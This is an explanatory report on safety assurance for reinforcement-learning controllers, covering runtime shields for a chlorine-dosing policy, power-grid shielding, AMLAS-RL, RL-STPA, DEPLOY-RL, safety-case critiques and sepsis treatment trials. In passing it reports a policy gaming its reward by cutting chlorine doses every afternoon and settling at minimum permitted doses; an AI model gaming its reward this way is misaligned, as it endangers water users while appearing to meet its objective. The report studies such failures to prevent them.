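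| Sensor check | If two outlet probes differ by more than 0.15 mg/L on two successive readings, reject the policy and dose a fixed 0.8 mg/L |
| Cut-off | If a separate analyser reads 1.5 mg/L, stop the pump and close the outlet valve |

The lower dose limit is meant to keep enough chlorine at the far end of the network, where three-eighths of it is left after 12 hours. A dose of 0.55 mg/L therefore arrives as 0.21, just above the minimum of 0.2. The limit also blocks the reward exploit described earlier, in which the policy cut the dose to 0.4 every afternoon, and the engineers who set it did not need to know about the exploit. But the shield's model of the network can be wrong, just as the policy's simulator can. If warm weather leaves only a quarter of the chlorine at the far end, a dose of 0.55 arrives as 0.14, and the shield permits a violation.

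If one outlet probe gets dirty and starts to read 0.3 mg/L too low, the policy raises the dose. After two readings, the sensor check switches control to the fallback, which needs only the water flow. In those ten minutes, the rate limit lets the dose rise by at most 0.1 mg/L. If both probes get dirty at the same rate, they will agree and the check will miss the fault, but the dose still cannot exceed 0.95 because that limit uses pump speed and flow instead of the probes.

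None of these rules helps if the pump stops responding to commands and runs at full speed. Suppose the outlet concentration rises by 0.1 mg/L per minute, and the utility must never let it exceed 2.0 mg/L. The analyser lags by three minutes and the pump takes another minute to stop, so the concentration rises by 0.4 mg/L after it passes the trip limit. The analyser may also read 0.1 mg/L too low, so the trip limit has to be 1.5 mg/L. A trip limit of 2.0 mg/L would let the concentration reach as much as 2.5 mg/L.

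A cut-off that stops the chlorine pump also has to close the outlet valve, or untreated water would flow into the town. A plant with a large tank of treated water can supply customers from it while staff repair the pump. If a plant pumps straight into the mains, closing the valve could leave the town without water. Such a plant may need a second chlorine pump with its own fixed dose.

### What CISA and its partners advise

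The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its eight partner agencies supports much of this design. It advises keeping a human in the loop for reasons of latency as well as safety. Where AI changes the control logic, the guidance suggests using safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes of state as points where a person steps in. A water utility could apply this without having staff approve all 288 doses a day. The software might act alone between 0.7 and 0.9 mg/L and request the operator's approval before going outside that range.

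The agencies want each AI-enabled process to have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control, which could trigger when output falls below a required level of performance or safety. They also want operators to add the new ways the AI can fail, and the steps for bypassing or replacing it, to their existing safety and incident-response procedures. The guidance gives no numerical thresholds, so a utility has to choose its own. For the chlorine controller, the threshold might be three rejected doses in an hour.

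Testing should begin on purpose-built equipment, where simple models allow quick changes. As the system matures, the tests should become more realistic, for example by connecting the real control hardware to a simulated process. Owners should move the system to the live plant only after enough of this testing, and should then test it further there. They should test for delays and compatibility as well as accuracy. The guidance also recommends sending data out of the OT network to the AI instead of giving the AI standing access to that network.

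CISA warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" because they can invent plausible but false information. Its overview places them mainly in business networks and puts predictive models closer to the equipment. The warning would cover a chatbot that decides whether to override the cut-off, but it does not cover a chlorine policy that can only output a dose.

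Some equipment suppliers would allow machine learning more control than this approach does. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) is a briefing from a supplier working group hosted by the International Society of Automation, but it is not the society's official position. It describes wrapping complex controllers in a simple logic device that engineers can test completely, much as this approach would. In the most critical applications, it bars generative AI from acting without a human but accepts machine learning that takes control, even within advanced safety systems, on the grounds that such software can be deterministic and testable.

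That argument is weak for a neural network. Deterministic software gives the same output for the same input, but that output may be wrong every time. It is also impossible to test every input. For example, a chlorine policy that takes seven readings, each with 100 distinguishable levels, has $10^{14}$ possible input combinations. A fixed dose limit can be tested in a way that the policy cannot, and putting a second neural network in the safety function would lose that advantage.

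### A shielded policy on a simulated power grid

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield on the same kind of grid simulator as RL2Grid. The controller has two layers. A learned policy proposes an action, and a shield simulates it one step ahead. The shield accepts the action if

$$\max_{\ell} \hat{\rho}_{\ell} \le \rho_{\max}$$

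where $\hat{\rho}_{\ell}$ is the predicted load on line $\ell$ as a fraction of its thermal limit. The paper's main text typically sets $\rho_{\max}$ to 1.0 and has the shield search for the closest safe alternative to a rejected action. Its appendix sets the limit at 0.98 and replaces a rejected action with doing nothing. The two parts also disagree about the available actions. The main text includes changes to generator output, while the appendix allows only doing nothing or disconnecting one line.

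Malik trained the policies on a 14-substation grid and also ran them on a larger one without retraining. In the stress tests, a line failed at the start of the episode. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, which is less than 17 hours if a step is five minutes. The "flat" policy in the table chooses grid actions directly, without the two-layer design.

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line load | Average overrides per episode |
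|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, normal | Flat policy | 164.3 | 0.92 | not given |
| Small grid, normal | Flat policy with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | not given |
| Small grid, line failure | Flat policy | 50.4 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small grid, line failure | Flat policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small grid, line failure | Two layers with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Flat policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
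| Large grid | Shield without two-layer policy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Two-layer policy without shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid | Two layers with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The shield roughly tripled the flat policy's survival after a line failure, which is the clearest evidence in its favor. But the average peak load was still 1.14, well above the limit the shield was supposed to enforce. After a failure, every action the equipment allows, including doing nothing, may leave a line overloaded, and a shield can only choose among those actions. This shield also looked only one step ahead.

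The two-layer controller did much better, but the shield probably contributed little. It intervened 0.25 times per episode, or about five times across all 20 episodes, so most of the improvement must have come from the policy or its restricted list of actions. Malik did not report a stress test of the two-layer policy without the shield, which would have shown how much the shield contributed.

On the large grid, all four controllers survived every step, so the test was too easy to show any difference in survival. The shield without the two-layer policy had a higher peak load than the flat policy. The shield also made its predictions with the same simulator that served as the grid, an advantage no real control room would have. The paper is a single-author preprint that still contains a drafting note about replacing its charts, and its results need independent replication.

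### Where the approach runs into trouble

A shield can enforce only limits that engineers know and can measure. The chlorine sensors don't detect pathogens, so contamination could make people ill while every reading stays within the band. The backup may be wrong too. Mao and colleagues point out that backup controllers usually rely on a physical model, which unforeseen conditions can invalidate. They give freezing rain as an example of hard-to-predict conditions. A triage policy may have no safe default, since testing nobody is unsafe.

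Hobbs and colleagues suggest giving the shield a model with a range of possible behaviours instead of a single prediction. For the chlorine plant, the shield would check each dose against the slowest and fastest plausible decay. Like randomised training, this does not protect against a hazard that nobody has identified, such as a pipe connected to the wrong tank.

Wider margins also reduce what the policy can achieve. If only a quarter of the chlorine survives in the warmest week, the minimum dose for that week is 0.8 mg/L. A utility that applied this minimum all year would never let the policy dose less than the fixed fallback does, so the policy could not save any chlorine and the utility would have no reason to buy it.

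Jäger and colleagues address this by calculating separate safe regions for different conditions in advance and selecting among them while the system runs. Their method also allows several fallback controllers, each suited to different situations. They tested it in simulation and on a small wheeled robot, where it shielded a controller that had learned by imitation. The safety check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control actions. The chlorine plant could similarly use a minimum of 0.55 in cool water and 0.8 in warm. But the robot's safety depended on only two quantities, its distance from the path and its heading error. A water network has a chlorine level in every pipe, so calculating its safe regions would be much harder.

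Switching can itself cause harm. Near the edge of the safe set, small changes in the readings can repeatedly turn the protection on and off, a problem called *chattering*. Jäger and colleagues warn that it makes control rougher and wears out actuators. At the chlorine plant, the pump could keep changing speed and send water with alternating high and low chlorine levels down the main. One alternative is to blend the two controllers' outputs gradually, but the outputs can cancel each other out, and the combination is harder to prove safe.

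The usual remedy is to keep the fallback in charge for a minimum *dwell time* and to set a stricter condition for handing control back. The chlorine fallback might run for at least two hours and return control only after both probes have agreed for 30 minutes. This stops the rapid switching, but a policy that triggers the fallback six times a day would then be out of use for at least half the day. During those hours the plant would run on a fixed dose, and the operators would still have a more complicated control system to maintain.

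Frequent overrides are a reason to investigate the policy, even if the shield has caught every bad action so far. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime protection should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

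## Arguing that the policy itself is safe

A shield checks each action against limits that engineers wrote in advance, but a policy can do harm through a long series of actions that all stay within those limits. The chlorine policy could settle at the lowest permitted dose, 0.55 mg/L, because that saves the most chemical. The shield would accept every dose, but the far end of the network would stay at 0.21 mg/L for weeks, with almost no chlorine in reserve if a main burst and contaminated water got in. The allocator could likewise submit a valid list of 1,000 travellers every morning for three months and never test anybody from a particular country.

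Engineers can write a rule against either pattern once they have thought of it. But shields struggle with behaviour nobody anticipated during design, as Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL-STPA*. The outer protections may also rest on an assumption about how often the policy will trigger them, and somebody has to justify that assumption. People who hold the second view conclude that a policy with real authority needs its own safety argument, with evidence from its requirements, training and tests.

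### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

Imrie and colleagues describe AMLAS-RL, a detailed procedure for building such an argument. It adapts AMLAS, which was designed for supervised learning, where software learns from labelled examples such as skin photographs marked benign or cancerous. Each of the six stages produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for it. If a requirement is not met, the team returns to an earlier stage.

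Their example is the simulated delivery vehicle mentioned earlier. It has to reach a goal in an area with eight unsafe zones and one obstacle, all in random places. It receives 48 range readings and sets the speed of each wheel. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

The first stage, *safety scoping*, describes the system and its surroundings and sets safety requirements that do not depend on the technology. The vehicle has three:

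- It reaches the goal with energy left with a probability of at least 0.6.
- It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- It hits the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

The second stage turns the three system requirements into requirements for the learned component. For an RL policy, these must apply to whole sequences of actions. A single wheel speed is usually neither safe nor unsafe, because its effect depends on where the vehicle is and what it does next, whereas in supervised learning a reviewer can mark each answer of an image classifier right or wrong. Since the policy controls the entire vehicle, the team kept the system requirements unchanged.

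The third stage is *data management*. In supervised learning, the team argues that its data set is relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. An RL policy generates its own data by acting in a simulator, so the team has to show that the simulator and the training plan produce data with the same four properties. For the chlorine policy, the data would be irrelevant if the simulated probes never got dirty, and inaccurate if chlorine decayed too slowly in the simulated pipes. The data would be incomplete if no training run included a heatwave, and unbalanced if heatwaves were so rare that the policy hardly learned from them.

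This stage also produces a training plan, a test plan for the developers and a verification plan. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while they build the policy.

In the fourth stage, the developers write the reward function, train the policy and test it. The vehicle gains reward for getting closer to the goal and is supposed to lose 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. But the printed formula subtracts costs that are already negative, so a collision would add 10 to the reward. This is presumably a misprint, because the trained vehicle usually avoids the obstacle. In a real safety case, a reviewer would have to compare the formula with the code.

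In the fifth stage, verification, the separate team ran 500 trials from random positions and 250 that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also used 5,000 trials to build a simplified model of how the vehicle moves between situations, then calculated the probability of each outcome with a program called PRISM.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | 500 random trials | 250 trials near the obstacle | Simplified model |
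|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 per mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle failed two of its three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to the third stage, so the vehicle never reached the sixth, in which the team tests the policy as part of the complete system. In the sixth stage, the team would also log errors as sequences and look for behaviour that the reward allows but that might damage the goods, such as always driving in reverse.

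The passing results do not show that the policy meets either requirement. The second requirement limits every mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the tests report only averages. If half the missions spent no steps there and the other half spent 31, the average would be 15.5, yet half the missions would break the limit. The failing average of 23.48 does show a violation, because at least one mission must have exceeded 20 steps. For the first requirement, 500 trials leave a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a result of 60.8% cannot show that the true success rate is at least 60%.

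The formal check is also inconsistent, because the paper first assigns code 2 to a collision and code 3 to reaching the goal, then swaps them in the properties for PRISM. As written, one property requires the vehicle to hit the obstacle at least 60% of the time. The reported results make sense only if the team used the correct codes when it ran the check.

Even so, the separate tests exposed a weakness that the developers had missed in 1,000 trials. At the chlorine plant, a separate team that ran its tests past midnight would have caught the policy that halved the dose every afternoon.

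### Questions for developers and claims about learning

Smaller teams may want a less demanding method, such as SAFE-RL, which is proposed in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025). It has 17 questions under three goals: readiness for real conditions, risk management and human control. One question asks whether the system can detect conditions outside its training. Developers must support each answer with evidence, either from a list of options or in their own words. Ordinary safety cases tend to affirm that a system is safe, and the questions are meant to counter that tendency.

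Three RL specialists applied SAFE-RL to their own work on drones and ground vehicles. When asked about unfamiliar conditions, one described a statistical measure of how far new readings lie from the training data. Another admitted to having no complete answer and assumed the drone already had some kind of anomaly detection. The published table puts a tick beside both answers. Asking the question revealed a gap, but somebody still has to decide that an assumption does not count as evidence. All three specialists had helped shape the questions, so this was not an independent test.

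SAFE-RL covers matters that the vehicle example leaves out, including what a human overseer sees, how that person takes control and what records remain after an accident, but it sets no numerical requirements. For the chlorine controller, it would establish that an operator can override the dose, whereas AMLAS-RL would require a figure for how often the policy lets the residual fall too low.

Bragg and Habli's earlier argument deals with policies that keep learning. It requires evidence that the current configuration and the fail-safe state are safe, that changes are safe, and that the system can reach the fail-safe state safely. AMLAS-RL mainly provides evidence about the current configuration, because its tests cover a single version of the policy.

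Bragg and Habli also want monitoring based on *leading indicators*, which show that the system is approaching danger before anything has gone wrong. At the chlorine plant, one such indicator could be the hours per week that the policy spends at its lowest permitted dose, which would reveal the pattern that the shield accepts. But they warn that tight constraints on learning can stop a system from finding a safer course of action than its designers knew about.

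### Finding hazards with RL-STPA

All of these arguments depend on a list of hazards, which is hard to write for a trained neural network. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT, treats accidents as failures of control rather than chains of component failures. Analysts draw the control structure, then ask how each control action could be unsafe. In a conventional drone, they can study navigation and obstacle avoidance as separate modules, but a learned policy goes straight from sensor readings to motor commands, so analysts have no such modules to study.

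Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore divide the mission into phases instead of dividing the software. They train the policy on the whole task, then test it separately on each phase while adding disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and delayed controls. When the policy fails a test, they either limit its use or change its training. The table lists their four types of unsafe action, with matching examples for the chlorine controller.

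| Type | Drone near a tree | Chlorine controller |
|---|---|---|
| Needed but missing | Takes no avoiding action | Keeps the same dose as the water warms |
| Taken when not needed | Swerves when nothing is there | Raises the dose because a dirty probe reads low |
| Wrong timing | Turns too late | Waits for the farthest sensor, which lags by 12 hours |
| Wrong size or duration | Turns too weakly | Keeps a high dose after a warm spell ends |

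The test case was a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest and had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. After 20 million training steps, the team tested it flying around a single tree, with 20 runs per condition. It succeeded every time in still air and in a breeze of 2.25 metres per second. The success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%.

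The paper concludes that the drone is safe to use in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second, with obstacles of the size used in training, but its results do not support this. Even in still air with one tree, the drone came closer than the minimum separation, which the analysis lists as a hazard. The 95% success rate also reflects one failure in only 20 runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate of about one in five.

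*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, an earlier set of slides by Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), reported that adding wind to the training raised success from 55% to 95%. The later paper omits this result for lack of space. The slides also describe the wind in the 55% condition as heavy, while the paper calls it medium. In still air, the slides show the drone keeping its minimum separation, but the paper says it did not. The improvement is plausible, since the drone had practised in wind, but these discrepancies need to be resolved before anyone relies on the result.

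The method is most useful for finding conditions that a single average score hides. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show that the list of hazards is complete, and they have published results for only one of the drone's three phases.

### Deploy, reject or abstain

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical rule for deciding whether to use the policy after testing. An operator first writes a *deployment contract* with four parts: the mix of conditions that the policy must handle, the highest acceptable failure rate $\epsilon$, an error level $\alpha$ for the decision rule, and a conventional controller as the fallback. The paper's experiments set $\epsilon$ to 0.05 and $\alpha$ to 0.10, with a mix of 70% ordinary and 30% stressful conditions.

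The policy gets a score in each set of conditions $x$:

$$F(x) = 1 - \left(0.5\,v + 0.3\,\text{CVaR} + 0.2\,\frac{t_{\text{rec}}}{H}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the rate of limit violations, CVaR measures how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are, and $t_{\text{rec}}/H$ is the recovery time as a fraction of the episode. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. The weights help define what "safe" means. For example, a 10% violation rate lowers the score by only 0.05, and a policy can lose 0.2 and still pass. A policy could therefore leave chlorine outside its band for more than two hours a day and pass if it did well on the other terms.

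The next step is a *boundary search*, which looks for the conditions where the policy goes from passing to failing. A statistical model predicts the score $\mu(x)$ in conditions nobody has simulated yet, along with its uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. The search then simulates the conditions with the highest value of

$$-\,|\mu(x) - 0.8| + \beta\,\sigma(x) + \gamma\,w(x)$$

where $w(x)$ is larger for conditions that are common under the contract, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the terms. The search therefore prefers conditions near the pass mark, conditions with uncertain scores and conditions that the plant will often meet. It needed 152 simulations per policy on average, compared with 280 and 320 for two other testing methods. Against the most similar method, which needed 185, the saving was 18%.

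A small neural network, the *certifier*, uses the search results to predict the policy's failure risk, $\hat{p}$. Because this prediction may be too low, the rule adds a safety margin by a method called *conformal* calibration. The team takes $n$ other policies, tests each one under the contract, and sets $y_i = 1$ if policy $i$ fails in more than 5% of conditions and $y_i = 0$ otherwise. The certifier's error on each is

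$$m_i = \max(0,\; y_i - \hat{p}_i)$$

This is zero for a safe policy and large for an unsafe policy that the certifier thought was safe. The margin $q$ is the error at position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$ when the team sorts the errors from smallest to largest. With 500 calibration policies, that is the 451st. The decision is then

$$\text{Decision} = \begin{cases} \text{deploy} & \text{if } \hat{p} + q \le \epsilon \\ \text{reject} & \text{if } \hat{p} > \epsilon \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

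Suppose $q$ is 0.02. A policy with a predicted risk of 0.01 is approved, and one at 0.08 is rejected. One at 0.04 falls between approval and rejection, so the plant keeps its conventional controller.

The team tested this on a simulated paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. On average, 4.4% of the policies that the rule approved were unsafe (the paper calls this the false-go rate), compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. The rule reached a firm decision on 88.6% of policies, which the paper calls coverage. Coverage includes rejections, so a rule that rejected everything would have 100% coverage and no false approvals.

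### What the 10% guarantee covers

Jang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

$$P(\text{deploy and unsafe}) \le \alpha$$

A new policy's error exceeds $q$ with probability at most $\alpha$. If the rule approves an unsafe policy, that policy's predicted risk is at most 0.05, so its error is at least 0.95. This is far more than $q$, which cannot exceed 0.05 when the rule approves any policy.

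This limits how often the rule both approves a policy and is wrong, as a share of all the policies it considers. A plant manager who has just received an approval wants to know something else, namely the chance that *this* approved policy is unsafe:

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{deploy}) = \frac{P(\text{deploy and unsafe})}{P(\text{deploy})}$$

If the rule considers 1,000 policies and approves 100, of which 60 are unsafe, the joint probability of approval and being unsafe is 6%. The guarantee holds, although most of the approved policies are unsafe. The manager cares about the probability that an approved policy is unsafe. The reported 4.4% estimates that probability, but it comes from experiments and the proof does not bound it.

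The rule never abstains if 49 or fewer of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe, because at least 451 errors are then zero, which makes $q$ zero. The guarantee adds little in this case, because if fewer than a tenth of all policies are unsafe, a plant could approve every policy without testing and still be wrong less than 10% of the time.

Once the calibration set contains 50 or more unsafe policies, the rule can approve a policy only if no more than 49 of the unsafe ones have a predicted risk below 0.95. With 150 unsafe policies, for example, at least 101 must have a predicted risk of 0.95 or higher. An accurate certifier might not meet this requirement. A policy that fails in 20% of conditions is unsafe under the contract, and the correct prediction of its failure risk is 0.20, but the rule records this prediction as an error of 0.80. If the calibration set contained 50 such policies,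 all predicted correctly, the rule could not approve any policy, even a flawless one.

One run of the method can produce both approvals and abstentions only if $q$ is above zero and no higher than 0.05. The paper reports neither $q$ nor the share of unsafe calibration policies, so readers cannot tell which of these cases its results come from. A utility considering the rule should ask for both numbers.

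The proof also requires the new policy to be *exchangeable* with the calibration policies, which roughly means that it came from the same process and nobody chose it for its results. But developers usually train many policies and submit the best, a kind of selection that Jang and colleagues list among the things that break their assumptions. If a company has 100 unsafe policies, each with an independent 2% chance of getting through by mistake, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. One remedy is to choose every calibration policy in the same way, as the best of 100, but 500 calibration policies would then take 50,000 training runs.

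All the results are simulated, and the guarantee holds only for the conditions in the contract. When the test conditions differed from the contract by 10%, the false-go rate rose to 7.2%. With a 30% difference, it reached 19.4%, or 9.2% if the team kept recalibrating with recent data. A water utility would have to state how often it expects heatwaves, burst mains and dirty probes, and it could easily be wrong by that much. Jang and colleagues recommend checking the simulator against the plant and running the policy in shadow mode, where it has no control, before relying on the rule.

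The contract may be the most useful part of the proposal. It requires the operator to write down the conditions, the tolerated failure rate and the fallback before anyone sees the result, which makes it harder to relax the standard for a policy the company already wants to use.

### When the argument follows the decision

The main objection to safety cases in general is that once an organisation has decided to use a system, the people who write its safety case may be under pressure to collect the evidence that supports the decision and overlook the rest.

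The best-known example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that it missed the main dangers. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the military had developed a culture of "paper safety", and listed prior assumptions of safety among its faults. The inquiry recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases".

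Leveson made the academic version of the objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". Even if it is true, the comparison would not show that safety cases cause accidents, since drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any form of regulation.

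The concern about bias is harder to dismiss. Hobbs (2015) says in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who advocate safety cases, accept part of this. In *Safety Cases*, they call the risk of bias credible and the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, but add that few other safety activities have better evidence.

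In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) recommends building challenge into the process and having independent people review the case at several points. After each step of the argument, the developers list reasons why it might be wrong. They then respond to each reason by rebutting it, changing the system or the argument, adding evidence, or planning checks for when the system is in use. In his insulin pump example, the developers first listed low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection as hazards. When they challenged that list, they added allergic reactions to the pump's materials, a hazard already known from earlier pumps.

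Independent review can also fail. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that the inquiry found significant failures by QinetiQ, the Ministry of Defence and BAE Systems, which produced the case. Hawkins draws a different lesson from the same inquiry, which concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have saved the aircraft.

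Independent reviewers of a learned policy should at least control some of the tests. The reviewers of the chlorine controller could write their own scenarios, keep them from the developers, and state before training which results would lead them to refuse approval. They would also need to see every policy the developers trained and discarded, since a good result is much weaker evidence if it is the best of a hundred.

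## Trialling the tool with the people who use it

The tests in the previous section ran the policy by itself. In practice, an operator or officer often decides whether to follow, change or ignore the policy's output. Supporters of the third view argue that the tool and its users together produce any benefit or harm, so an institution should test them together as a single intervention, as medical researchers would test a new treatment.

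Most of the evidence comes from studies of sepsis, in which a severe infection makes organs fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. The right doses for an individual patient are uncertain.

A tool that performs well on past data can still worsen outcomes in live use. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) cites a kidney-injury alert that did this, though an earlier paper by an overlapping team says more cautiously that a trial of such an alert showed possible harm in some contexts. Poor advice may also do less damage than its error rate suggests. In an experiment reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), doctors who saw the tool's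 recommendation and then decided for themselves chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed it.

### From old records to a randomised comparison

The cheapest trial is *retrospective*. Researchers run the tool on old records and compare its choices with what staff did and what happened next. For a policy, this requires off-policy evaluation, because the records don't include the outcomes of actions that nobody took.

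Retrospective tests can still show where a tool is weak. Sivaraman and colleagues tested their tool on the records of 6,928 patients. It ranks 12 treatment plans by predicted risk of death, so it is not an RL policy, but it gives the same kind of advice. On a score that combined survival with changes in the severity of illness, its choices scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' choices, but 2.98 points lower among patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems. The second difference could be due to chance, but the drop in performance from simple patients to complicated ones, where doctors most want help, was statistically significant.

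Before anyone uses a tool on patients, experts can also review its advice blind. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* proposes a "Clinician Turing Test", in which clinicians try to tell a tool's treatment recommendations from decisions made by real doctors. This would catch bizarre advice, but it would also pass a tool that copies doctors' usual mistakes and might fail one that had found better treatments.

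In a *silent trial*, the tool runs on live data while nobody sees or acts on its output. This reveals practical faults such as late laboratory results, missing fields and readings in the wrong units. It is less useful for judging how well a control policy performs. Suppose the chlorine policy would dose 0.6 mg/L while the existing controller doses 0.8 mg/L. Every later reading reflects the controller's dose, so the trial never shows how the policy would respond to the results of its own doses. A silent trial of an allocator has a similar problem, because nobody tests the travellers that only the allocator would have picked.

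In the next stage, a few trained staff use the tool under supervision, and somebody watches what they do with its output. Under DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for this stage, researchers should describe the users, the errors and how people worked with the tool, as well as its accuracy. A trial of this size can reveal a confusing screen or an alarm that everyone ignores, but it has too few cases to measure a modest change in deaths or illness.

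A randomised comparison can measure such a change. CONSORT-AI, the reporting guideline for these trials, adds AI-specific items to the usual ones for medical trials, including how the tool handled its inputs, how people interacted with it and what errors it made. Researchers often have to randomise staff or sites instead of individual cases, since a doctor who learns something from the tool will apply it to the next patient too. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, a trial of AI feedback on sepsis care, compared groups of emergency physicians for this or a similar reason. Physicians in the control group treated 121 of the patients, and those in the intervention group treated 180.

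A water company with ten plants could use a *stepped* design, introducing the chlorine controller at one plant each month in random order. The plants still waiting would show how much the weather changes the results. A company with only one plant could switch the controller on and off in alternate weeks, but it would have to discard the data from the first day or so of each week, while water treated before the switch cleared the pipes.

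These guidelines set out what researchers should report but set no standard for the results, so a complete and honest report can describe a bad tool. They also cover some stages better than others. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis therapy, recommends another guideline, TRIPOD+AI, for prediction models. TRIPOD+AI suits a model that estimates the risk of sepsis better than a policy that chooses doses.

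### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician is an RL policy that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. Its developers trained it entirely on doctors' past decisions, using the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in the United States, without experimenting on patients. Each of its 25 actions combines a fluid dose with a vasopressor dose, and its reward depends on whether the patient was still alive after 90 days.

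*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) estimated that the policy's choices were better on average than the doctors'. Deaths were also least common among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the policy would have chosen. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to advice from a tool based on the AI Clinician, quotes an estimate that models of this kind could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%.

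Comparing deaths between patients whose doses matched the policy's and those whose doses did not can mislead, because the two groups may differ in how ill they were. Suppose the doctors give 800 mildly ill patients the low doses the policy recommends, but give 200 gravely ill patients high doses where the policy recommends moderate ones. If 5% of the first group and 40% of the second die, deaths are far less common where the doctors and the policy agree, even if the dose makes no difference. Researchers can adjust for the severity of illness, but only as far as the records capture it.

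In 2019, Jeter and colleagues challenged the 2018 claim by examining the treatments the policy proposed for individual patients. The developers also published a clarification, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They wrote that the system showed how RL "could be used to make useful recommendations", a more modest claim than the original title's "learns optimal treatment strategies".

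Festor, Jia and colleagues published the first detailed safety study, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, in 2022. They applied AMLAS, the method for supervised learning that AMLAS-RL later adapted. They worked with clinical experts to define four hazardous decisions, then counted how often doctors had taken them.

| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often doctors took it |
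|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressors and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 356 of 661 (53.8%) |
| Normal blood pressure but signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

The original policy made fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors in three scenarios, with no significant difference in the third one listed. The team then added a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision and retrained the policy. Across 984,269 decision points, the doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original policy would have made 20,079, and the retrained policy would have made 18,929.

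That is 12% fewer than the doctors made, but 18,929 is still a lot for a policy trained to avoid those decisions. All four hazards depend on recorded measurements and doses, so a simple check outside the policy could have caught every hazardous decision. The check would still need a safe alternative dose, which is harder to define.

The labels are also doubtful. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated in more than half of the cases, mostly in patients who were otherwise less ill, and they may have had good reasons. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some patients were near the end of life and that others needed an unusual blood pressure. A patient with a bleed around the brain, for example, may need it kept high.

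The study also estimated each policy's overall value, at 99.5 for the original, 90 for the retrained version and 0 for the doctors. The 2018 design gave 100 points when a patient survived and deducted 100 when a patient died. If the study used the same scale, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient with sepsis survived, so the estimate is hard to take literally. The team describes the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that nobody should use as it stands, and left field testing for later.

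That testing has been slow. In 2018, Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* announced plans for a trial in UK hospitals. The first prospective study, XP1, covers four intensive-care units. According to its protocol, *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, the study aims to confirm that the software runs reliably on live hospital data. Off-duty doctors, not the ones treating the patients, assess the software's recommendations.

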